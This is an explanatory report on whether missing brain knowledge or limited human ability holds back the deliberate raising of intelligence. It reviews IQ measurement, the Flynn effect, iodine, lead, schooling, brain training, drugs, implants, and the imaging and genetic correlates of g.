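# Whether missing knowledge or limited ability holds back the deliberate improvement of human intelligence

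## What the question asks

People have long wanted to be more intelligent, but no known method raises a healthy adult's intelligence by much. There are three main explanations. Scientists may not yet know enough about the brain. Human minds may be too limited to work out how to improve themselves, whatever facts they have. Or there may be few gains to find, however clever or well informed the people looking for them are.

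The lack of progress is odd given what else people have achieved. In roughly ten thousand years they have invented farming, science and computers, and earlier inventions helped to bring about later ones. Yet the brain has stayed much as it was. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a paper on what happens when a mind can improve itself, Yudkowsky (2013) observes that people have never been able to use these discoveries to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level workings.

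"Much as it was" needs some defence. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022), Gingerich combined fourteen studies of fossil skulls and dated the last phase of growth to between about 700,000 and 10,000 years ago. Researchers disagree about whether the brain then held steady or shrank, but neither side reports growth. In *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (2022), Villmoare and Grabowski averaged skull measurements by century and found no trend over 300,000 years, and no change with the arrival of farming. DeSilva and colleagues replied in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that the averaging had hidden a real decline of 100 to 150 cubic centimetres, about one standard deviation, within the last 10,000 years.

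Genes have changed too. In 2026 Ali Akbari, David Reich and colleagues published an analysis of DNA from 15,836 people of Europe and the Middle East. They found that variants now associated with longer schooling and higher intelligence scores had become more common, which Stewart-Williams reads as strong evidence that natural selection favoured them. Infobae's *La evolución humana se aceleró en los últimos 10.000 años* (2026) reports that other geneticists are more cautious. Shamil Sunyaev of Harvard told it that the biology behind the statistical signal is very hard to guess, and Iain Mathieson of the University of Pennsylvania has reservations about the conclusions on complex traits. The brain has probably changed somewhat, but nobody changed it on purpose, and neither the skulls nor the genes suggest a change nearly as large as the growth in knowledge.

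### Capacity, knowledge and tools

If a large group of people take twenty different mental tests, those who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. General intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind these positive correlations. An intelligence test estimates it and reports the result as an IQ, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15:

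IQ = 100 + 15z

Here z is how many standard deviations a person is above or below the average for their age. An IQ of 130 means z = 2, which puts someone in about the top 2 percent.

An IQ of 130 does not mean that a person is 30 percent more intelligent than someone who scores 100. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, stresses that IQ, unlike length and weight, has no true zero and mainly ranks people against one another. A rise from 100 to 103 need not represent the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 133 to 136. This makes it hard to show that intelligence has improved. A student who sits a test while ill and again when well will probably score higher the second time, but the new score is only a better estimate of the same ability. Practice with the questions can also raise a score. And if a treatment raised everybody's ability equally, and the test's publishers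 then recalculated the average, every IQ would stay the same. Haier would prefer a measure with a true zero, such as the milliseconds a person needs for a standard mental task, but he wrote that no such scale of intelligence yet existed.

There is also some doubt about what g is. Yarkoni, in *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, favours an explanation that Godfrey Thomson proposed a century ago. If test performance depends on a great many separate mechanisms, and each helps on several tests when it works better, a common factor will appear in the scores even if the mechanisms are unrelated. On this account, the brain contains no single quantity to increase, but improving enough of the mechanisms would still raise scores on all kinds of tests.

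People who hope for greater intelligence are interested in cognitive capacity, which is what a mind can do with its own memory, speed and reasoning, apart from what it has learned and the tools it uses. Working memory, the amount a person can hold in mind and work on at once, is part of capacity, while algebra is learned knowledge and a notebook is a tool. All three let a person solve harder problems, and an observer can easily mistake one for another. The McGovern Institute's *The quest to understand intelligence* describes a nine-year-old on a Chinese game show who divided a twelve-digit number by a six-digit one within seconds. She said she did it by picturing an abacus, a technique she had practised intensively, though it looked like a feat of raw memory and speed.

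Schooling gives a more ordinary example of how people can gain knowledge without a measurable gain in capacity. Amy Finn and her colleagues studied more than 1,300 eighth-graders in Boston, some of them at charter schools that put special weight on test results. The McGovern Institute reports that the charter pupils improved more on the school tests but were no better than the others in working memory, processing speed or reasoning.

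Deliberate improvement here means a lasting rise in cognitive capacity, brought about on purpose in people who are not ill or deprived. This excludes coffee, because its effect wears off, and feeding a malnourished child, because that restores a capacity that hunger had held down. It also excludes natural selection, which had no purpose, and an algebra course, which adds knowledge rather than capacity.

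### Two imagined tests

If today's researchers, no cleverer than they are now, received a library with every fact about the brain that they lack, could they raise human intelligence? This report calls that question the library test. The library would include a complete connectome (a map of all the neurons and the connections between them), the effect of every genetic variant, and the behaviour of every kind of cell while a person learns. It would leave out any description of a treatment that raises intelligence, such as one that adds thirty IQ points, because anyone who could read it would pass the test.

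The abler-minds test replaces the library with researchers who are as far above today's best scientists in ability as those scientists are above the average person. They have only what is already in the journals and databases. They may think and calculate, but they may not run new experiments, since those would supply new facts.

Missing knowledge is a limit if people with today's abilities could improve intelligence once they had the missing facts, and ability is a limit if they could not do so even with all the facts. The two tests have four possible combinations of results.

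| Library test | Abler-minds test | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | Knowledge is the limit, and cleverness cannot replace the missing facts |
| Fails | Succeeds | Ability is the limit, and the present facts are enough for a good enough mind |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Neither is a limit that the other cannot make good |
| Fails | Fails | Both limit, or the obstacle lies somewhere else |

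Both tests could succeed for two reasons. Facts and ability may be substitutes, as when a good detective infers from two clues what a poor one must hear from a witness. Or people may already have enough of both, and lack only the money, time or permission to experiment on human beings. The tests would give the same result in either case, because a group that can already succeed would also succeed with extra facts or extra ability.

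The result is harder to interpret if present researchers fail with the library and abler researchers fail without it. Success may require both the library and abler minds, in which case knowledge and ability are both limits, or it may be impossible for anyone. Giving the abler researchers the library would show which. If they still failed, the obstacle would lie in the brain being improved, and it would be misleading to blame the people trying to improve it. Strictly, the definition of the ability limit fits any case in which present people fail with all the facts, but their ability is to blame only if abler people would have done better.

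### Persons and communities, reach and rate

Yarkoni imagines something close to this library test and is confident that no individual would pass it. He argues that even if all the facts about the brain were recorded, no single person could absorb and combine them, and neuroscientists would keep asking questions that had already been answered. He does not think the understanding of a whole field is subject to the same limit.

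Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2019), in *The end of science?*, put more weight on the community. People extend their minds with instruments, notation and shared work, and can combine these aids with no obvious limit. The three authors also distinguish an accurate scientific representation of something from an intuitive grasp of it, so a field might accurately represent something that none of its members intuitively grasps. An essay in The Conversation makes the related point that what human brains can achieve depends on whether one means brains alone or brains with their tools.

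Improving intelligence depends on the research community's collective ability, since a treatment works whether or not any one person understands the whole explanation. Individual limits could still matter indirectly, because a thousand laboratories can divide up the measurements, but one person may have to think of the idea that connects two of them.

A limit on what people can ever reach is also different from a limit on how fast they get there. Cognitive closure, the supposed inability of a kind of mind to grasp certain truths however long it tries, is a limit on reach. Most practical worries concern the rate. By Yarkoni's deliberately rough arithmetic, if neuroscientists now know a thousandth of what there is to know about the brain and their knowledge grows by 3.5 percent a year, it will be complete in 200 years. At 7 percent it would take about a century, and at 1 percent nearly 700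 years. Knowledge is eventually complete in all three cases, but 700 years is too long for somebody who hopes that their grandchildren will benefit.

So both imagined tests need a deadline. Without one, the library would make little difference to anyone who could eventually write it, and slow thinking would not count as a limit. A fifty-year deadline could well give the opposite result from a thousand-year one.

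### Understanding the brain and changing it

Whether anyone can understand the brain and whether anyone can improve it are separate questions, though they are easily confused. Natural selection enlarged the human brain over hundreds of thousands of years without anyone understanding how it worked, and farmers bred better cattle long before there was a science of genetics. Astronomers, on the other hand, understand a good deal about the Sun but cannot change it.

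Yarkoni thinks it is probably pointless to look for one coherent explanation of g, just as nobody looks for a single cause of differences in height. Yet children in many countries have grown taller on better food, which required no unified theory of height. Anyone who argues that the brain is too complicated to understand must therefore also show that improvement depends on understanding. How much understanding it needs, and of which parts, may differ a lot between a drug, a genetic change and an implant.

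### Where missing facts come from

To discover a fact, somebody has to think of the question, build the instrument and recognise the result. The library test leaves out these steps and takes the facts as given. It is therefore worth asking why a fact about the brain is missing.

Some facts are missing because they take time to collect. To learn whether a treatment in infancy produces more capable adults, even the ablest investigator has to wait about twenty years for the infants to grow up. Other facts are missing because nobody has had the right idea, or because the measurement needs a microscope that nobody has worked out how to build. Abler researchers might have found those facts decades ago. If so, today's knowledge limit is indirectly an ability limit, because people of present ability could succeed with the facts but have not been able enough to find them.

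Ability also depends on knowledge. Modern scientists owe much of their effectiveness to statistics, chemistry and well-equipped laboratories, all of which earlier people had to discover or invent. A community that seems to lack ability may instead lack knowledge that it has not yet produced. The distinction between missing knowledge and limited ability is still useful, but only when applied to particular facts and periods. For any missing fact, one can ask whether more able people with the same equipment and time would have found it.

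This circular relation is also a large part of why the subject attracts so much interest. Tomaso Poggio, who works on machine learning at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that all other problems become easier to solve if a better understanding of intelligence helps people become smarter or build machines that help them think. Those problems presumably include improving intelligence itself.

### Whether the brain has room to improve

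Even with enough knowledge and ability, the attempt might fail because the brain itself leaves little room for improvement. The usual reason for suspecting this is the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an improvement, why has evolution not already made it? A Scientific American blog post applies this question to the stimulant drugs Provigil and Ritalin. If sharper attention and less need for sleep are so useful, why have people not evolved to have them without the pills? The post's answer is that too much memory or attention is itself harmful. Astrobiology Magazine's *Why Aren't We Smarter?* reports a similar warning, from a paper that Thomas Hills of the University of Warwick co-wrote, that any increase in thinking ability is likely to bring problems.

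One of Yudkowsky's three scenarios for the future of intelligence is an extreme version. In it, people try genetic engineering, drugs, brain-computer interfaces and even cloning Einstein, but all of these fail because most intelligence turns out to be impossible to reproduce or not worth the cost.

Finding that intelligence cannot be raised is very different from finding that the drawbacks of raising it outweigh the benefits. If no change to the brain can raise capacity, even abler researchers with the full library would fail. If some changes can raise it but have drawbacks, present researchers with the library might well succeed, and people would then have to decide whether to accept those drawbacks. A brain that burned more energy could have been a serious handicap to a hungry forager, but it might be a minor inconvenience to somebody who lives near a supermarket. A greater risk of epilepsy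 or psychosis would still be serious today.

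## What has raised human intelligence so far

One way to judge whether the brain has room to improve is to look at what has already raised people's test scores. The largest rise on record, which nobody planned, came during the twentieth century, when average IQ scores climbed by about three points a decade. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, takes that figure from two large meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many earlier studies). *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports that scores in some countries rose by seven or eight points a decade. Psychologists named the pattern the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s.

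Researchers can measure the rise in intelligence test scores by giving the same people an old and a new version of a test, or by giving one version to people born in different years. With the first method, a group that scores 105 on the old version and 100 on the new one shows a rise of about five points, because publishers reset the average to 100 for each version. Either method can mislead, because a new version may contain different kinds of question and a later sample may include different sorts of people. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, used both methods on 1,187 children from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took tests between 1957 and 1999, and found the rise with each.

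A rise of three IQ points a decade adds up to thirty points in a century, or two standard deviations. At that rate, the average person in 1920 would score about 70 on today's norms, close to the usual cut-off for an intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that half the population had such low ability, so some of the rise probably reflects something other than g.

Each part of a test has a g-loading, which is how closely scores on it follow the common factor, g. If people had simply gained g, their scores should have risen most on the parts with the highest loadings. Giangrande and colleagues found that scores on puzzles with blocks and pictures rose more than the loadings predicted, and scores on verbal questions rose less. Because of such uneven gains, some psychologists call the Flynn effect "hollow", meaning that people got better at certain kinds of question without becoming more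 intelligent. Others reply that better living conditions let people specialise, so uneven gains would be expected even if g also rose. Earlier studies conflict, and the Louisville data do not settle the matter, because uneven gains can still include some gain in g.

The rise has also reversed in some places. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, 2018) uses scores from the tests Norway gives young men for military service, covering men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose among men born up to about 1975 and fell among those born later. Men born in 1991 scored five points lower than those born in 1975, according to the World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018).

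One explanation for the fall in scores was that less able parents were having more children. If that were the whole cause, brothers born ten years apart would still score about the same on average. But Bratsberg and Rogeberg found the same rise, turning point and fall among brothers, so something in these families' surroundings must have changed. They write in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling but genes are not to blame* that they cannot identify what it was from their analysis.

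Results from other countries are similar but less consistent. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population-Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,474 German pupils on reasoning with figures and found a fall of about five IQ points in a decade. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* reports that Dworak and colleagues found signs of a decline over 13 years among 394,378 people in the United States who took an online test. Older Europeans, however, have been improving. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* summarises a study by Denise Andrzejewski and colleagues of more than 128,000 people aged 50 and over between 2005 and 2022. The number of animals a person could name in a minute rose by the equivalent of four IQ points a decade, while scores in simple arithmetic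 rose by less than one. Much of the gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for age and schooling, and they do not think it was a rise in g.

Changes in everyday life may explain part of these shifts in test scores without any change in capacity. Norwegian conscripts scored worse on arithmetic and vocabulary from the mid-1990s. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* mentions two likely reasons: young people had come to rely on digital tools for sums, and the vocabulary test contained outdated words. In Austria, according to *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while correlations between different abilities weakened, perhaps because people were becoming more specialised.

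So the environment can greatly shift a whole population's test scores within a lifetime. Genes change too little between generations to explain the rise in scores. But the rise was not deliberate, and no one knows how much of it reflected greater cognitive capacity.

### Iodine and lead

Better health is one likely contributor, and in two cases researchers have a fair idea of how much it matters. One is iodine, which the thyroid gland needs to make hormones that the growing brain depends on. American companies began selling iodised salt in 1924 to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid. Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, compared men born before and after the change, in places with little natural iodine and in places with plenty. They used wartime postings as a rough measure of ability, because the army tended to send recruits with higher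 test scores to the air forces. They estimated that iodised salt had added about 15 IQ points in the quarter of the population with the least iodine.

That estimate is indirect, but research elsewhere points the same way. *The effects of iodine on intelligence in children* (Qian et al., 2005) pooled Chinese studies and put the loss from severe deficiency at about 12 IQ points. Correcting a mild deficiency may bring little gain. *Effect of iodine supplementation in pregnant women on child neurodevelopment* (Gowachirapant et al., 2017) reports a trial that gave either iodine or a placebo to 832 mildly deficient women in India and Thailand. The two groups' children did about equally well on tests at age five or six.

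Lead harms intelligence in early childhood. *Low-level environmental lead exposure and children's intellectual function* (Lanphear et al., 2005) combined studies that had followed 1,333 children. An increase in blood lead from 2.4 to 30 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of about seven IQ points, and more than half of that loss occurred below 10 micrograms. The studies were observational, and poorer families often live with more lead, so poverty could explain some of the difference, though the researchers adjusted for such factors as well as they could.

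The damage is also hard to undo. In 2001, Rogan and colleagues published a randomised trial of 780 young children with raised blood lead. The drug succimer lowered their blood lead but did not improve their test scores. Prevention appears to give a lasting benefit because the brain then develops normally. Few of these studies tested g separately from the total score. Providing iodine and cleaning the air, like feeding a malnourished child, restore capacity and so do not count as deliberate improvement.

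### Schooling

The best evidence for lasting gains in healthy children comes from schooling. People who stay at school longer score higher on intelligence tests, but more able pupils also tend to stay longer. To separate the effect of schooling from that of earlier ability, *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 42 data sets on 615,812 people, all from studies that accounted in some way for earlier ability.

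Some of these studies adjusted adults' scores for their results on a test they had taken when young. Others used changes in the law. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different municipalities, so economists could compare boys who had to stay on with boys who did not. The remaining studies used the birthday cut-offs for starting school, because one of two children born a few days apart may have had a whole year more of lessons.

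| How the studies allowed for earlier ability | People | Average age at the later test | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adjusting for a test taken when young | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |
| Changes in the length of compulsory schooling | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Birthday cut-offs for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |

The 5.2-point figure is a poor guide to adult intelligence. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed these children into adulthood, and many of the tests covered material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. The legal changes are more informative because the gain they produced did not shrink with age, and people of about 70 still scored roughly two points higher for each added year of school. However, these laws affected only pupils who would otherwise have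 left as early as possible, and pupils who would have stayed anyway might gain less from a further year.

*Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a stand-in for schooling itself. It estimated a similar gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 IQ points, for each year of schooling.

University seems to add less. Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, pointed out that studies adjusting for a childhood test remove only part of the advantage that future students already had, because a score at age ten is an imperfect measure of ability at eighteen. The rest of that advantage looks like an effect of university. When they corrected for this in a large British survey, the gain fell to 0.4 points a year, which would make a four-year degree worth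 less than two points.

Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains from each year of school add up, and they thought each further year would probably bring less. Multiplying the yearly gain by twelve years of school, which gives 25 points or more, may therefore overstate the total effect.

Most of the studies they pooled could not show whether schooling raises g. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* (Ritchie, Bates and Deary, 2015) used better data for this question, from 1,091 Scots. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all took a varied set of tests at about 70. If schooling had raised g, people with more schooling should have done better on every test, with the largest gains on the tests that correlate most strongly with g. The scores fitted better with separate gains on seven of the ten tests and no effect on g.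 The three tests that showed no separate gain all required people to remember and repeat sequences, which is close to a pure measure of working memory.

This is a serious objection to counting schooling as a way of raising capacity, though it rests on one group of people and on a statistical model that fitted only moderately better than its rivals. Results from children are more favourable. Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022), in *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, studied 6,567 children aged nine to eleven and found that schooling raised working memory and reasoning as well as knowledge. Two years of schooling had a larger effect than differences in family background or polygenic scores (predictions that add up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants). The charter-school pupils in Amy Finn's study showed no such gain, but they had a different kind of schooling from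 their peers rather than more years of it. Perhaps schooling improves children's working memory but the advantage disappears by old age. Nobody has followed the same pupils for long enough to find out.

Researchers have also found no lasting effect of extra schooling on the structure of the brain. Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16 in 1972, and Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, compared brain scans of people born just before and just after the cutoff date for the new rule. They found no difference in the size of the brain, the thickness of its outer layer or the condition of the nerve fibres that connect its regions. They estimate that only about a tenth of their sample stayed in school because of the law, which makes a small effect hard to detect. Standard scans also cannot show changes in individual connections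 between neurons.

How schooling raises scores is therefore uncertain. It may exercise memory and reasoning while the brain is developing. It may also teach useful strategies and test-taking habits, as *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests, in which case part of the gain is knowledge rather than capacity. The effects of ordinary schooling seem to last longer than those of special pre-schools and other programmes designed to help young children's minds, which tend to fade by early adulthood. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that people with more schooling go on to more demanding jobs, which may keep their abilities in use.

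### Brain training

Working memory looked like a promising target for a quicker method, because people who can hold more in mind also tend to reason better. In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that practicing a memory game improved scores on a reasoning test. In the game, called the n-back task, players say whether each item in a sequence matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The number of steps increases as players improve.

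By 2014 Haier could list several failed attempts by other laboratories to repeat the result. Thomas Redick and colleagues ran a randomised trial with a placebo task and found no improvement in reasoning, working memory or perceptual speed. Roberto Colom and colleagues found gains on individual tests but none in the underlying ability the tests have in common, and suspected that the training had made people better at handling visual patterns.

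The early trials were too small to say much about modest effects. A trial that compares the average scores of two equal groups after training needs roughly this many people in each:

n = 16 / d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations, and the formula gives the group size needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A gain of three IQ points is a d of 0.2, so each group needs about 400 people. Jaeggi's first study had about 70 in all. A trial of that size will usually miss a three-point gain, and if the result is statistically significant, the estimated gain will probably be too large.

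Reviews of many trials are better evidence. *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (Simons and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the studies that training companies cited to support their products. It found plenty of evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less that they improve at similar tasks, and little that they improve at distant tasks or in daily life. *Near and far transfer in cognitive training* (Sala and colleagues, 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses and found that the effect on distant tasks fell to about zero when the comparison group also had a convincing activity. One would expect this if working memory and reasoning go together because both depend on something else, such as the control of attention, since practice at the game could then improve working memory without improving reasoning.

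### Whether a higher score is higher intelligence

Haier concluded more broadly from the training studies that nobody had yet shown a rise in general intelligence from any treatment, including early childhood education. His main reason was that IQ has no true zero and so is not a ratio measure.

On the Celsius scale, too, twenty degrees is not twice as hot as ten, but a thermometer can still show that a heated room has become warmer than the unheated one next door. Similarly, a randomized trial could show that a treatment had raised intelligence, provided that the scores rose because g rose. Saying that somebody had become ten percent more intelligent would require a ratio scale. IQ points may also differ in size along the scale, which makes gains hard to compare but does not make every gain doubtful.

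Haier's practical objections are harder to answer. Every score contains some error, and many training studies relied on a single test, which contains more error than a set of tests. If researchers pick people with low scores, some of those people will have had a bad day and will do better next time without any help. An average can also hide how many of the trained people improved, whether anyone in the comparison group improved as much, and whether the gains came on the easy questions or the hard ones. Haier wanted to know all three, but most studies did not report them.

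Research since 2014 has addressed some of these objections. Studies of school-leaving laws compare large populations whose schooling differed for reasons unrelated to ability, so neither practice nor a bad day can explain their results. Researchers are also more likely to test for g directly, as Ritchie and colleagues did with the Scottish data and Giangrande and colleagues did with the Louisville children. Haier's central conclusion has held up fairly well. Studies published in 2026 still report results in IQ points, and it remains unclear whether schooling, the strongest case, raises g.

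### Drugs, stimulation and implants

People have used coffee and chocolate to sharpen their thinking for millennia, as American Mensa's *Pick Your Brain* notes. Modern stimulants are stronger, but trials in healthy adults have been disappointing. Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled placebo-controlled trials of single doses in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance on mental tests by about 0.2 standard deviations and modafinil by about 0.1, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, 0.2 standard deviations would be three points, but these tests mostly measured attention, memory and self-control rather than g. The effect of a dose also wears off within the day.

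Better attention does not always lead to better thinking. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers either a stimulant or a placebo and asked them to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On the drugs, people spent longer on each problem and tried more combinations, but chose them less well. Those who had done better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs. A common explanation is that a healthy brain already has about the right amount of the chemicals these drugs increase.

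Electrical and magnetic stimulation of the brain through the skull has produced some encouraging results and many inconsistent ones. In *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults* (2022), Grover and colleagues applied weak alternating currents to people aged 65 and over for 20 minutes on four consecutive days, and their recall of word lists was still better a month later. The effect lasted longer than that of any stimulant, but remembering words is one skill, and older people may be regaining an ability they had lost. American Mensa repeats a more striking claim, that magnetic pulses halved the training time military drone pilots needed. Even if that is right, it shows that people learned a particular job faster, and the long-term effects are unknown.

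Brain-computer interfaces, devices that pass signals between the brain and a machine, have progressed faster, but towards restoring lost abilities rather than raising intelligence. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card et al., 2024) describes a man whom motor neurone disease had left almost unable to speak. Electrodes in his brain picked up the signals for the words he was trying to say, and a computer turned them into text with about 97 percent accuracy. The device gave him back a way to express words he could already think of. Kernel, which Bryan Johnson founded with $100 million of his own money, first planned an implant for people with damaged memories and hoped to move on to healthy people later. For now, the risks of brain surgery are easier to justify for a patient who cannot speak than for a healthy person who would like a better memory.

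### Why the successes came without brain science

The large gains in intelligence came from protecting children from nutritional deficiencies and poisons, and perhaps from giving them more years of school. Well-fed, educated adults have gained little from anything tried so far. Embryo selection is a separate case because it picks among possible children by their genes and does not change anyone who already exists.

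None of the successes required much knowledge of the brain. The companies that put iodine in salt were trying to prevent goitre. Governments made children stay at school so that they would learn more, and schools existed long before anyone discovered the neuron. This counts against the idea that people must understand intelligence before they can raise it. But these gains have a limit. A child who has enough iodine does not benefit from twice as much, and a country can remove lead from its petrol only once. In Denmark the Flynn effect was strongest among the lower scorers, as one would expect if better conditions mainly helped people who had been held back. None of this shows that the same approach could raise a healthy person's intelligence well above its present level.

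People have wanted to be cleverer for thousands of years, and have taken many substances in the hope of it, but only recently could they test whether anything worked. The first practical intelligence test dates from 1905. Without one, nobody could have noticed a gain of three points or distinguished it from the alertness that follows a cup of coffee. Large trials of training and drugs in healthy people mostly date from the last few decades, and much of the related work on implants aims to treat illness. These trials make an easy success with puzzles or existing pills look unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence about methods that nobody has yet tried in healthy people, such as changing how a brain develops or adding to it with an implant.

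## The view that knowledge of the brain is missing

On one view, the drugs and games that failed to raise intelligence were guesses, because nobody knows what makes one brain more capable than another. Doctors first used modafinil to treat narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep without warning, and healthy people began taking it in the hope that being more awake would also make them smarter. Jaeggi's memory game had a better rationale, but nobody knew whether a larger working memory causes better reasoning.

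Doctors began treating Parkinson's disease with levodopa, now the standard drug, because they knew what patients' brains lacked. In 1960 Herbert Ehringer and Oleh Hornykiewicz found that people who had died with the disease had very little dopamine in the parts of the brain that control movement. Doctors then gave living patients levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, and some who could barely move began to walk. Nobody can yet name anything that a brilliant brain has and an average one lacks, so nobody knows what a similar treatment for intelligence should supply.

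Haier is among those who think that advances in DNA analysis, brain imaging and drug research might one day raise intelligence, though he doubts the claims made for training. There is still a lot to learn. Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, reviewed a decade of research and found many new but modest correlations, and almost no explanation of how any of them arises. In 2025, *Electrophysiological resting-state signatures link polygenic scores to general intelligence* still described the mechanisms as hardly understood.

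### What researchers know about more intelligent brains

Brain size is the oldest candidate. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and confirmed that those with larger brains tend to score higher, though earlier summaries had disagreed about how much. In the UK Biobank, a very large British health study, the correlation between brain volume and g was 0.276, according to *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that one measure accounts for:

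r² = 0.276² ≈ 0.08

Brain volume therefore accounts for about 8 percent of the differences in g. Someone who guessed that every stranger had an IQ of 100 would typically be wrong by 15 points. Knowing each stranger's brain volume would cut the typical error to about 14.4 points. Size is also unlikely to matter most. Men have considerably larger brains than women on average, but the sexes hardly differ in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain make up for the difference.

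Researchers have also tried to link intelligence to particular brain regions. In 2007 Rex Jung and Haier proposed the parieto-frontal integration theory, which attributes differences in intelligence mainly to a network linking the frontal lobes, behind the forehead, with the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head. They relied on 37 mostly small studies, and Deary and colleagues note that even the best-supported regions appeared in at most 60 percent of the studies.

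Larger studies have not settled the question. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, measured the surface of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in 11,289 people. Intelligence was most strongly linked to part of the frontal lobes and had little link to the parietal lobes. Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026), in *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, studied the white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that connect brain regions, in 38,824 people. They found strong links in almost every parietal region. The results could both be right, because the two teams measured different tissue, and Chou's team used a single two-minute reasoning test while Buchanan's used several tests. But Buchanan's team also found that between 40 and 53 percent of the 818 connections they examined correlated with g, depending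 on how they measured the connections. Small correlations seem likely to appear almost anywhere in the brain if the sample is large enough.

Geneticists first tested genes they had reason to think affected intelligence, and almost none of the results held up. The main exception was a variant of the APOE gene, which accounts for about 1 percent of the differences in intelligence among older people. Researchers then searched the whole genome. In 2011, the first such study with more than 3,000 people found no individual variants linked to intelligence, but by 2018, studies of over 200,000 people were finding hundreds.

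Van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search so far and found 620 common variants in data on 490,700 people (*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*). Many of those people had never taken the fluid intelligence test, so the researchers estimated their scores from 82 other facts about them. Some of the variants may therefore reflect schooling or income rather than intelligence. *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates* pooled six related mental traits and found 3,842 places in the genome that affect them. It identifies only 13 variants as likely causes with high confidence, because people inherit neighbouring variants together and a correlation cannot show which of them has the effect.

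| What researchers measured | Share of differences in test scores | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
| Total brain volume | 8% | Deary and colleagues |
| Surface area of the cortex | 3% | Chou and colleagues |
| Three measures of white matter, at age 73 | 10% | Deary and colleagues |
| Many features of brain structure together, at age 73 | up to 18% | Deary and colleagues |
| Score built from 818 connections, tried on new people | 2–7% | Buchanan and colleagues |
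| Polygenic scores, tried on new people | 4–11% | Deary and colleagues |
| All common genetic variants together | 16% | van den Berg and colleagues |
| All genetic differences, estimated mainly from twins | about 50% | Deary and colleagues |

These shares overlap, so they cannot be added up. A person's genes affect the size of their brain, for example, and a larger brain has more connections. The twin figure is the largest but the least useful to anyone who wants to change a brain, because it does not identify any genes. Some small studies have reported much higher figures for brain connections, including 40 percent in a sample of 296 young adults, but small samples tend to produce inflated figures.

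### What an engineer would still need to know

Someone who wanted to build a more capable brain from these findings would need answers to at least these questions:

- Which of the differences cause higher intelligence, and which only accompany it?
- Should each feature increase or decrease, and by how much?
- Which cells, connections or molecules underlie the features that a scanner can show?
- Does the change still work in an adult, or only while the brain is developing?
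- Do several changes add up in one brain, and do they still help beyond the range found in people alive today?

The first question has partial answers. Chou and colleagues used Mendelian randomisation, which treats the genetic variants people inherit by chance as a natural experiment. If variants that enlarge the cortex are also associated with higher intelligence scores, a larger cortex probably helps raise those scores. They found evidence that a larger cortical surface raises intelligence, but also that higher intelligence enlarges the surface. Deary and colleagues advise caution with this method because parents both pass on their genes and shape the home, so an effect of the home may be mistaken for an effect of the child's variants.

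The right direction of change is no clearer. Among adults, a thicker cortex goes with higher scores, but several studies of ten-year-olds found the opposite. An engineer would also not know whether to increase or decrease brain activity. *Structural-functional brain network coupling during cognitive demand reveals intelligence-relevant communication strategies* describes the neural efficiency hypothesis, which originally held that more intelligent people's brains are less active during a task, mainly in the frontal lobes.

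A few genes do have large effects, but the known variants lower intelligence. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which rare, damaging variants affect test scores. All of them lower scores, typically by 4 to 15 IQ points, and more than half of the genes were already known causes of developmental disorders. Knowing that damage to a gene impairs intelligence does not show how to improve it.

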